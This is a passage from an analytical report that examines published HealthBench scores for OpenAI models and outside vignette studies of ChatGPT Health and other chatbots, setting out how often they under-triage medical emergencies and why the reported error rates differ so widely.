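and it runs from about 14 to about 430. A common approximation that uses logarithms gives about 13 to 210 instead, so the upper end depends heavily on the method. The lower end is more stable, and "more than tenfold" would be a safer description of the improvement than "over 50x".

Changing a single grade would also change the ratio a lot. It would rise to 103 if a physician overruled the grader on one of gpt-5-thinking's two failures, and drop to 34 if a physician found a third.

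The ranking within the GPT-5 family is much less certain than the improvement over GPT-4o. On the same assumption, gpt-5-main made nine urgent errors and gpt-5-thinking-mini made seven. The interval for the ratio of gpt-5-main's errors to gpt-5-thinking's would run from about 0.9 to 43, which just includes 1, or no difference.

A paired test could settle this better, because both models answered the same conversations. It counts only the conversations that one model failed and the other passed. If gpt-5-main also failed both of the conversations that gpt-5-thinking failed, seven conversations would count against gpt-5-main and none against gpt-5-thinking, and the difference would be significant (p = 0.016). If the two models failed entirely different conversations, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.065). The published percentages fit both cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System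 Card* (2026) used an exact paired test to mark significant changes in how often models produced content that OpenAI's policies forbid, but it gave no such test for the health scores.

### What happened to the urgent test

OpenAI still reported an overall HealthBench Consensus score in five documents from 2026 but left out the result for the urgent subset: the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the GPT-5.5 Instant card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* and the GPT-6 Astra card. These documents therefore don't show whether the 0.4% rate changed.

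The Consensus score is not much help in detecting changes in urgent errors. If 500 of its 3,671 conversations were urgent, a tenfold rise in urgent errors, from 0.4% to 4%, would lower the overall score by only about half a point. Scores for OpenAI's main models have varied between 94.4 and 96.3 since GPT-5, so a drop of that size would not stand out.

The GPT-5.3 Instant card comes closest to filling the gap. GPT-5.3 Instant was a fast model that OpenAI released in March 2026, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on all three HealthBench sets: 54.1% against 55.4% on the full test, 25.9% against 26.8% on Hard, and 95.3% against 95.8% on Consensus. The average length of the answers was nearly the same. OpenAI also listed the main changes on particular Consensus criteria:

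- asking for context when important information is missing: up 4.4%
- hedging when the uncertainty cannot be resolved: up 4.0%
- accuracy where local healthcare may matter but the user has not made that obvious: down 5.5%
- seeking context before referral: down 10.1%

The drop in seeking context before referral is the largest of the four, but it barely affected the overall Consensus score. Its effect on patients is unclear, because a model that fails to ask questions might send someone with a strained muscle to hospital or miss the detail that makes a vague complaint an emergency. OpenAI should publish this kind of breakdown for every model, including the emergency criteria even when they have not changed.

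### Scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released several models between GPT-5 and Astra. The last was the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as a flagship (Sol), a cheaper model (Terra) and the fastest and most cost-efficient one (Luna). The scores below come from the GPT-5.5 card for the first five models and from the Astra card for the rest. Each cell gives the length-adjusted score, followed by the raw score in brackets.

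| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional | Average length on HealthBench (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 (63.1) | 34.7 (41.6) | 95.6 (96.0) | 46.2 (51.0) | 2,904 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 (64.2) | 25.4 (41.4) | 95.0 (95.8) | 39.6 (48.0) | 4,222 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 (60.7) | 34.3 (38.9) | 94.4 (94.7) | 45.9 (50.0) | 2,645 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 (55.7) | 29.1 (30.3) | 96.3 (96.4) | 48.1 (51.9) | 2,275 |
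| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 (58.4) | 31.5 (33.8) | 95.6 (95.7) | 51.8 (57.2) | 2,313 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 (55.6) | 33.1 (31.1) | 95.5 (95.3) | 60.5 (64.1) | 1,764 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 (58.7) | 32.7 (34.3) | 95.1 (95.2) | 57.7 (62.4) | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 (55.4) | 32.0 (31.4) | 95.1 (95.1) | 55.7 (59.8) | 1,930 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 (56.9) | 36.6 (34.2) | 95.5 (95.4) | 64.7 (68.2) | 1,760 |

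In the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra, the adjusted score rose by 0.6 points on HealthBench, 1.9 on HealthBench Hard and 18.5 on HealthBench Professional, and fell by 0.1 on HealthBench Consensus. The raw HealthBench score fell by 6.2 points, but Astra's answers were about 40% shorter.

### Why HealthBench Hard seemed to fall

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard. GPT-4o scored 0.0%, but HealthBench reports negative averages as zero, so its actual average may have been lower. In April 2026 OpenAI reported a raw score of 33.8 for GPT-5.5. That is more than a quarter lower than gpt-5-thinking's score, but it may not mean that OpenAI's models got worse at difficult health conversations.

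Most of the apparent fall has other causes. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI explained that it was using an updated implementation of HealthBench and had recomputed the scores of earlier models. GPT-5 scored 41.6 when OpenAI ran it again. The card calls this model simply "GPT-5", but it is almost certainly gpt-5-thinking, because gpt-5-main had scored only 25.5% in August. GPT-5.5 also wrote shorter answers, and short answers meet fewer criteria. Using OpenAI's own length penalty, the fall of 12.4 points breaks down like this:

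| Cause | Points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's score changed when OpenAI recomputed it (46.2 to 41.6) | 4.6 |
| Answers became shorter (2,880 to 2,289 characters on Hard) | 4.6 |
| Difference that remains after length adjustment (34.7 to 31.5) | 3.2 |
| Total | 12.4 |

OpenAI did not explain in the card what the updated implementation changed. It noted that comparison scores come from the latest version of each model, so an update to GPT-5 itself could account for some of the first 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 Instant helps isolate the effect of the implementation, because OpenAI scored it in both March and May 2026 and its answers were about equally long each time (2,101 and 2,145 characters on the full test). Its raw score fell from 55.4 to 51.5 on HealthBench, from 26.8 to 23.5 on Hard, and from 95.8 to 94.9 on Consensus. A drop of three or four points on HealthBench or Hard therefore seems to be a normal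 effect of the new implementation. On Consensus, the 0.9-point drop was larger than most of the differences between one model and the next.

The remaining 3.2 points could be a real decline. To remove the gap completely, the length penalty on Hard would have to be about 6.6 points per 500 characters, not 3.92. But OpenAI gives no margin of error for these scores, and adjusted scores on Hard have varied widely, from 34.7 for GPT-5 to 25.4 for GPT-5.1, which lost 16 points to the length penalty alone, and then 34.3 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 may have been slightly worse than GPT-5 at these conversations, and Astra, at 36.6, is slightly better than both.

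### The noise ceiling

A test is saturated when leading models score so close to its limit that it no longer separates them. OpenAI described a version of this when it said HealthBench was approaching a "noise ceiling", although a score of 58 out of 100 does not look like a limit. The idea is that many of the lost points no longer reflect bad answers, so a better model could not gain them. They come from grading mistakes, criteria another physician would not have written, and criteria no answer of reasonable length could fully meet.

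On Consensus, for example, if the grader wrongly failed 4.5% of good answers, a model that never made a mistake would score 95.5, which is Astra's adjusted score. A grader error rate of about that size is plausible, given how often physicians disagree about the same criteria. The small gaps between Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, and Luna, its fastest model, also support the idea that grader errors limit scores. Sol was only 0.4 points ahead of Luna on Consensus and 1.2 points ahead on HealthBench, compared with 4.8 on Professional.

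OpenAI's main evidence comes from its internal testing, where gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on the older sets did. It has not published those tests in the card. The scores could also mean that OpenAI's models got better at answering clinicians' questions and stayed about the same at answering the public's. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent set of medical tests, describes Professional as 525 cases in which a model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician and is scored against a physician's rubric for that case.

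Physicians could test OpenAI's explanation by comparing GPT-5's and Astra's answers in the same HealthBench conversations, without knowing which model wrote each answer. If they clearly preferred Astra's answers, the flat scores would be due to the test. Astra's gain of 3.5 points over Sol on HealthBench Hard suggests that scores can still rise somewhat.

The urgent subset has too few failures left to compare models reliably, but its grader is clearly not too harsh. A developer would need nearly 12,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 0.4% from one of 0.2%. That is more than three times the number of conversations in Consensus. Writing harder urgent conversations would take less work than collecting that many answers.

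On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores because it had misconfigured the model's runs. The comparison models' scores did not change. OpenAI did not describe the misconfiguration or give the earlier scores in its change log, so readers cannot tell from the corrected card whether the error was larger than Astra's 1.3-point lead over Sol on HealthBench. Anyone who cited Astra's HealthBench results between 3 and 22 September should check them against the current table.

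### The fast models most people use

ChatGPT usually answers questions with a faster model than those in the table above. From late 2025 to August 2026, OpenAI used its "Instant" models for this, then replaced them with versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's length-adjusted scores for the Instant models are below, and those for GPT-5.6 are in the August update.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
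|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 49.6 | 21.6 | 95.2 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 50.6 | 23.3 | 94.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two tables because OpenAI released two versions under the same name. The July version, which remained in OpenAI's coding and work products, scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional. The August version, which went to paying ChatGPT users, scored 54.0. OpenAI ran its safety tests of the August models at their lowest reasoning setting because that is how most people use them. If it did the same for HealthBench, the setting may explain part of the gap.

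Claim checking shows much larger gains for the fast models than HealthBench does. In its announcement *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to the system card, the high-stakes prompts were deliberately difficult.

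The 52.5% reduction covers all the high-stakes fields together. If medicine, law and finance had each supplied a third of GPT-5.3 Instant's errors, the medical errors could have stayed the same while the other two fell by 79% each. That is unlikely, but a separate figure for medicine would show whether it happened. A percentage reduction also doesn't show the starting error rate. A drop from 20% of claims to 9.5% is a 52.5% reduction, and so is a drop from 2% to 0.95%.

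In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three of its prompt sets, including the high-stakes one. Luna made over 60% fewer errors on the high-stakes prompts and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. If the prompts and the grader stayed the same between May and August, the reductions reported in those two months would together mean that Sol made about a fifth as many errors on high-stakes prompts as GPT-5.3 Instant. Over the same period, the Consensus score rose from 94.6 to 95.5.

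Claim checking and the Consensus criteria measure different faults, so these results don't conflict. Taken at face value, they mean that OpenAI's fast models got much better at stating facts in 2026 but only a little better at the behaviour that physicians had agreed was critical.

The larger GPT-5.5 model's improvement over GPT-5.4 depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. On the conversations that users had flagged, OpenAI found GPT-5.5's individual claims "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Taken literally, the 23% would mean that at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, but OpenAI may have meant that 23% fewer claims were wrong.

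Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kind of test, and OpenAI reports the largest gains at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning. This matters for urgent questions because people in a hurry are unlikely to choose a slower mode.

### The physician panel of June 2026

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compared answers from physicians and models, and directly examined missed warning signs. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared those answers with answers from several models, judging accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following, and helpfulness for making a health decision. The comparison covered 3,500 reviewed responses.

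The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those from the older models and those written by physicians. It also found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags (signs of a possibly dangerous cause) or failed to refer the person to care, and fewer in which it failed to ask for more context or adapt to local healthcare.

This is better evidence than another HealthBench score because physicians, rather than a language model applying a rubric, judged the answers. They also counted a failure that matters in an emergency, and compared the models' answers with what a doctor would write with time to look things up.

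OpenAI describes the result for red flags only as "fewer" and gives no rates, which weakens the evidence. Representative health conversations probably include few emergencies, so the counts may be small. Suppose the 3,500 responses came equally from physicians and four models, and one conversation in twenty contained a red flag. Each group would then have 35 relevant responses, and a model that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of about 8%. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model. Even without labels, reviewers might recognise a chatbot's style and prefer its fuller answers for reasons that have little to do with safety.

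OpenAI also claimed in the post that GPT-5.5 Instant performed comparably to its frontier reasoning models on its most challenging health evaluations, but the scores in its own cards are hard to reconcile with this. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional and 22.9 on HealthBench Hard, while the full GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 and 31.5. OpenAI based the claim on an aggregate of several health evaluations, some of which may have favoured the Instant model. It also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, and the post may describe that newer version. OpenAI also reported a 71% fall in flagged factual problems in live health traffic, but that figure comes from automated monitoring, not from the panel.

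### Other developers and newer models

OpenAI's scores can't be used to rank its models against Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. LLM Reference, a third-party site that tracks test results, warns that the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards are not comparable with OpenAI's official Professional score for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores for the same model can differ by several points even between two versions of OpenAI's own implementation, as happened with GPT-5.2 Instant. A fair comparison would need one group to run all the models with the same grader, settings and length adjustment.

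OpenAI has also released newer models since the September card on Astra. Its list of releases includes GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT from 7 October, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report focused on professional work, coding and cost. A day earlier, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, OpenAI announced "improved clinical answers" in its product for healthcare organisations. Astra's September scores may not apply to these later models, and the 0.4% urgent-error rate predates those scores.

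## Triage tests with written patient cases

OpenAI chose the conversations, criteria and grader used to calculate its 0.4% error rate. Researchers outside the company mostly use vignettes, short written patient cases for which physicians have decided how soon the patient needs care. In the vignette test that has drawn the most attention, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

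### The ChatGPT Health study

The researchers questioned ChatGPT Health through its website between 9 and 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch. They had written 30 scenarios covering 21 medical domains, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood results.

Each of the 60 vignettes was tested under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether the message included someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance or no transport.

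Three physician authors independently set the correct level of urgency for each case, using 85 guideline citations that one of them had compiled. They agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Half of the cases had a single correct level, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels. For example, a patient with a suspected clot in the leg could see a doctor within 24–48 hours or go to the emergency department.

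Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, give an explanation of at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to choose even if it would normally have responded with a question first. They published the full prompt.

These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
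|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

As the table shows, ChatGPT Health got 35% of the mildest cases and 48% of the most serious cases right, so its failure rates were 65% and 52%. The abstract is easy to misread because Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the most dangerous failures were at the extremes, then put 35% and 48% in brackets after the mildest and the most serious cases. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reported both figures as failure rates.

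The mix-up makes little difference for emergencies, because both numbers are close to half. For mild cases, it makes a product that was right about one time in three appear right two times in three. ChatGPT Health's errors on mild cases were mostly advice to book an appointment, and it sent none of these cases to the emergency department. It did much better when it had test results. It sent 13 of 16 patients with a mild sore throat to a doctor when it had only their symptoms, but none when the message included a negative strep test.

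### The two scenarios behind the 52%

The four emergency vignettes came from only two scenarios. One was an asthma attack in which the patient's breathing was starting to fail, which the abstract calls impending respiratory failure. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that mostly affects people with type 1 diabetes. The supplement breaks down the under-triage by scenario:

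| Scenario | With findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues added the four textbook emergencies on 27 January, after a referee worried about how few emergencies they had tested. OpenAI may have changed the model by then. Including these four emergencies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both rates depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose to write, so neither is the rate for emergencies in general.

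The 52% excludes many conditions that most people would call emergencies. Suspected appendicitis, bleeding from the stomach and a brief stroke-like attack were among 12 scenarios where the physicians accepted either seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours or going to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option in 73% of its responses to these scenarios, and the study counted those responses as correct. The scenario closest to the man with the tight chest was new chest pain on exertion, for which the correct answer was to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The study therefore provides little evidence of how ChatGPT Health would have answered him.

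The number of responses also makes the test look bigger than it was. Sixteen versions of one asthma case share the same wheeze, the same inhaler and the same blood results, so once a few answers are in, the rest are fairly predictable. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent responses is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of responses, m is the number per vignette and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same vignette. The counts in the table above give a ρ of about 0.62 for the original emergencies. The 64 responses are then worth 64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six independent ones. Grouping them by scenario instead of by vignette gives about three.

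If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% interval around 52% would be about 39% to 64%. For three failures in six cases, it is about 12% to 88%. The correlation is a rough estimate from four vignettes, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. A journal referee made the same point about the whole study in the review file that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, writing that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations barely affect its output.

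The repeats are still useful for comparing conditions within the same case, as intended. The researchers found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to care, but the data can't rule one out. For Black patients compared with white patients, the data are consistent with anything from 8 points less under-triage to 14 points more.

### Answers that recognised the danger

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had wheezed for 12 hours and used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The fastest he could breathe out was about 62% of his personal best. His carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which is a bad sign during an attack because hard breathing should lower it. ChatGPT Health's responses usually identified a problem. They then told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, citing that he could still speak in full sentences and wasn't using his neck muscles to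 breathe.

The ketoacidosis patient was 23 and had blood results typical of the condition. In the failed responses, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly but called it early or mild and cited his normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. It never under-triaged him when given only his symptoms. Each version of the case had 16 responses, so the difference could be partly due to chance, but the normal results seem to have made the model more likely to advise waiting.

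Most of these errors are failures to escalate care rather than hallucinations. The asthma patient could speak in full sentences and the other patient's potassium was normal, but the advice was wrong. The "usual correction plan" that Ramaswamy and colleagues criticise in their reply to the referees may be the closest to a false statement, because no such plan exists for treating ketoacidosis at home. If the model told a patient that one did, that statement was a hallucination.

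The distinction affects what a developer should fix, because better fact retrieval would do little for a model that already has the facts. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) cites a study of the same triage task by Basu and colleagues, who found a 53-point "knowledge–action gap" in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Four attempts to correct the gap didn't work reliably.

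Psychiatric cases show a similar pattern. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) examined the chatbots' explanations for 23 under-triaged emergencies. The chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly, but justified a 24–48 hour wait because the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't violent. The absence of one well-known warning sign seems to have outweighed the signs that were present, as with the asthma patient who could speak in full sentences.

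A user couldn't have spotted the bad answers from the chatbots' stated confidence. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and even this small difference could have come from some cases being easier than others. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots gave high confidence for all 23 missed emergencies.

### Relatives' opinions and crisis messages

Some of the messages included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and others contained a false alarm. Such remarks can anchor a judgement by pulling it towards an opinion heard early on. In cases with two acceptable levels, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the recommendation differed from the baseline in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is larger than the fourfold rise in the raw percentages because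 the statistical model compares responses within each case.

The abstract describes the effect as relatives and friends minimising symptoms, with most shifts towards less urgent care, but that majority was narrow (21 of 40). Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the levels the physicians had accepted. In the urgent and emergency cases with a single correct level, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (15 of 112) than without (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that a friend's opinion can sway ChatGPT Health in a borderline case, but it provides no evidence that such remarks made it miss clear emergencies.

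The researchers also recorded whether the website showed a "Help is available" banner linking to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one case, a 27-year-old man had thought about taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results. They then wrote five more scenarios, bringing the total to seven, each in two versions. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

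The counts in the supplement fit an inconsistent pattern much better than the inverted one Ramaswamy and colleagues describe, in which the banner is more reliable for patients at lower risk. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 23 of 96 to patients with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to a patient with passive thoughts. All 23 in the middle group came from a single scenario. In their reply to the referees, Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves say they found no systematic relationship with severity. The inconsistency is still a problem, because blood results have no bearing on whether someone thinking about an overdose should see a helpline number.

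### OpenAI's response and a replication

OpenAI objected to the format of the test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Gizmodo reports that OpenAI also objected to judging immediate triage decisions and promised further safety updates. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that OpenAI built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, describe ChatGPT Health as having reached millions of users. The number of users affects how many people were at risk, but not the error rate.

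The researchers argued that their test was, if anything, easier than real use, because the vignettes were clear and complete, while real patients leave things out. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but a chatbot may recover part of what a patient left out by asking questions, which the researchers did not allow in this test.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format affected the results. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the companies' APIs.

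The first experiment used 17 new scenarios. Five models chose the right triage level 63.6% of the time in the exam-style format and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages freely. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in 25 of 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

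If the research had ended there, OpenAI's objection would look very strong. The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes, in the version with a white man and no added remarks or obstacles, and the result went the other way. These are the under-triage rates for six models on the four emergency vignettes:

| Wording of the case | One letter | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
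| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

Free answers produced more under-triage. Two language models assigned each free answer a level, so some of the difference may come from the grading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the graders assigned "24–48 hours" to every answer below the emergency level, even though many of those answers had advised the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't measure them.

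The four-level scale has no level for advice to seek care "today". A patient who follows that advice is much safer than one who waits two days, so the 50% figure overstates the danger in the free answers. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe, including both sampled answers to the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

This defence doesn't fully apply to ChatGPT Health. In the original study, it chose a letter that the prompt defined as 24–48 hours. Its explanations often recommended "prompt" evaluation, but a user who followed the chosen level could have stayed at home until the next day.

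Fraile Navarro and colleagues also suggest comparing their rates with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same version of the four emergency vignettes. One of those four answers recommended care that was not urgent enough, a rate of 25%. That rate is misleadingly low because the comparison includes the only one of ChatGPT Health's 16 responses that sent the symptom-only asthma patient to the emergency department. With its usual answer, the rate would be 50%.

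The replication therefore reproduced only part of the original result. Given the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department for ketoacidosis every time. But they under-triaged the symptom-only asthma case in 8 of 12 responses, which is not much better than ChatGPT Health's result.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, from a team also led by Fraile Navarro, found the same inconsistency in small open models. Multiple choice helped Qwen and the larger version of Google's Gemma but hurt the smaller Gemma, which recovered when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which option. Because the effect changes direction from one model to another, researchers can't correct test results by applying the same format penalty to every model.

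None of these experiments let the patient reply, although 37% of the free answers in the replication contained at least one question and 60% made emergency care conditional on information the model didn't have. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted replies, so that every model gets the same answer to the same question. Such tests would address OpenAI's argument much more directly. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, from the original authors' institution, lists different follow-up topics, including children's care, medication safety and languages other than English.

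### The same cases across model generations

Testing several model generations on the same vignettes removes the differences in cases and scoring that make most published error rates hard to compare. The clearest improvement in missed urgency came early, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* used the cases of 37 emergency department patients and found that ChatGPT's triage was unsafe for 15 of them (41%) with GPT-3.5 and 8 (22%) with GPT-4. Eight cases went from unsafe to acceptable and one went the other way, which would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.04 in an exact paired test). Two symptom checkers, Ada and WebMD, had slightly lower rates of unsafe triage than GPT-4, at 14% and 19%.

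*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested each of 22 OpenAI models ten times on the same 45 cases. The cases came from real people who had described their symptoms in an online community. For each case, the models chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

Accuracy ranged from 44% for gpt-4.1-nano to 74% for o1-mini, with no overall improvement over time. The error counts for three of the models show what happened:

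| Model | Correct | Errors | Errors that were too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 45% | 247 | 247 |
| o4-mini-high | 69% | 140 | 96 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 52% | 217 | 216 |

GPT-5.2 is less accurate than o4-mini-high, but it gave advice that was not urgent enough only once in 450 responses, compared with 44 times for the older model. GPT-5.2 may therefore be the better model for someone worried about a missed emergency.

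The test provides very little evidence about how models handle emergencies, because only two of its 45 cases were emergencies. Every model except GPT-5 got both right every time. GPT-5 got 2 of 20 responses wrong without reasoning and 3 of 20 with it. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of a model's ten answers to each case raised average accuracy by 4 points, because most errors were over-triage. But GPT-5's errors on emergencies were all on the same case, so it would have gotten that case wrong under this rule. Developers therefore shouldn't use overall accuracy to choose such a rule.

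Weilnhammer and colleagues provide a larger set of emergencies. They ran 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of them emergencies, and compared an older and a newer model in four families:

| Family | Older and newer model | Change in overall accuracy | Change in emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 4 and 4.6 | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5 and 3.1 | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
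| GPT-5 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | −2.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Grok | 3 and 4 | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

The test had 28 emergencies, so a change of 3.6 percentage points is one case and 7.1 points is two. Performance on emergencies showed no detectable trend, partly because the chatbots were already good at them. Across all 15 chatbots, 23 of 415 responses to emergencies were under-triaged, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. The large change was in Gemini's handling of the less serious cases.

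The conditions favoured the models being tested. The messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the right answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the cases and messages and were also among the models tested. The researchers anticipated this and repeated the test with messages from a different model.

These studies don't reproduce the fall from 20.6% to 0.4% that OpenAI reported between GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking. They can't refute it either, because GPT-4o had already recognised both emergencies every time in Kopka and colleagues' test, so later models could not score higher.

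### Why one test gives 52% and another 0.4%

The two figures differ by a factor of about 130, and the tests behind them differ in almost every respect:

| | OpenAI's urgent set | ChatGPT Health study |
|---|---|---|
| System | gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT Health, with gpt-5-mini thinking behind it |
| Cases | Urgent, possibly ambiguous conversations; number unpublished | Four vignettes about two conditions |
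| Failure | Not informing the user appropriately | Any level below "emergency department now" |
| Answer | Free reply | Short explanation and one letter |
| Standard | Physicians' criteria, applied by a language model | Levels set by three of the authors from guidelines |

Some of the gap comes from a difference in the systems tested. ChatGPT Health appears to have used the smaller reasoning model, and OpenAI's urgent-error rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini was 1.4%, not 0.4%. Comparing 52% with 1.4% reduces the factor to about 37. The product built around the model probably accounts for little of the rest. In the data that Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable triage level for 80.0% of the 60 vignettes in their basic version, and the six models without the product averaged 81.8%. However, the proper comparison would be to test the smaller model on its own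 on those cases, and nobody has done that.

Miss rates depend heavily on the choice of cases. The same product missed the emergency in 88% of its asthma responses and in none of its stroke responses. Other vignette tests contain mostly recognisable emergencies and report few misses. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies, including a stroke and sepsis, to the emergency department, but zero misses in five cases is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to 52%. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached 89% accuracy, and most of their errors were in choosing between a routine appointment and staying at home.

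The choice of cases can't explain the whole difference in error rates. If a model missed 52% of the harder emergencies and none of the textbook ones, its overall error rate would be 1.4% only if fewer than 3% of the cases were the harder kind. OpenAI describes its urgent conversations as potentially ambiguous, so it is unlikely that 97% of them were as clear-cut as a stroke.

The result also depends on the reference standard. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the patients in the asthma cases had to go to the emergency department. That objection is reasonable for the version that gives only symptoms, but much weaker for the version with raised carbon dioxide, a sign of impending respiratory failure according to the guidelines in the original study.

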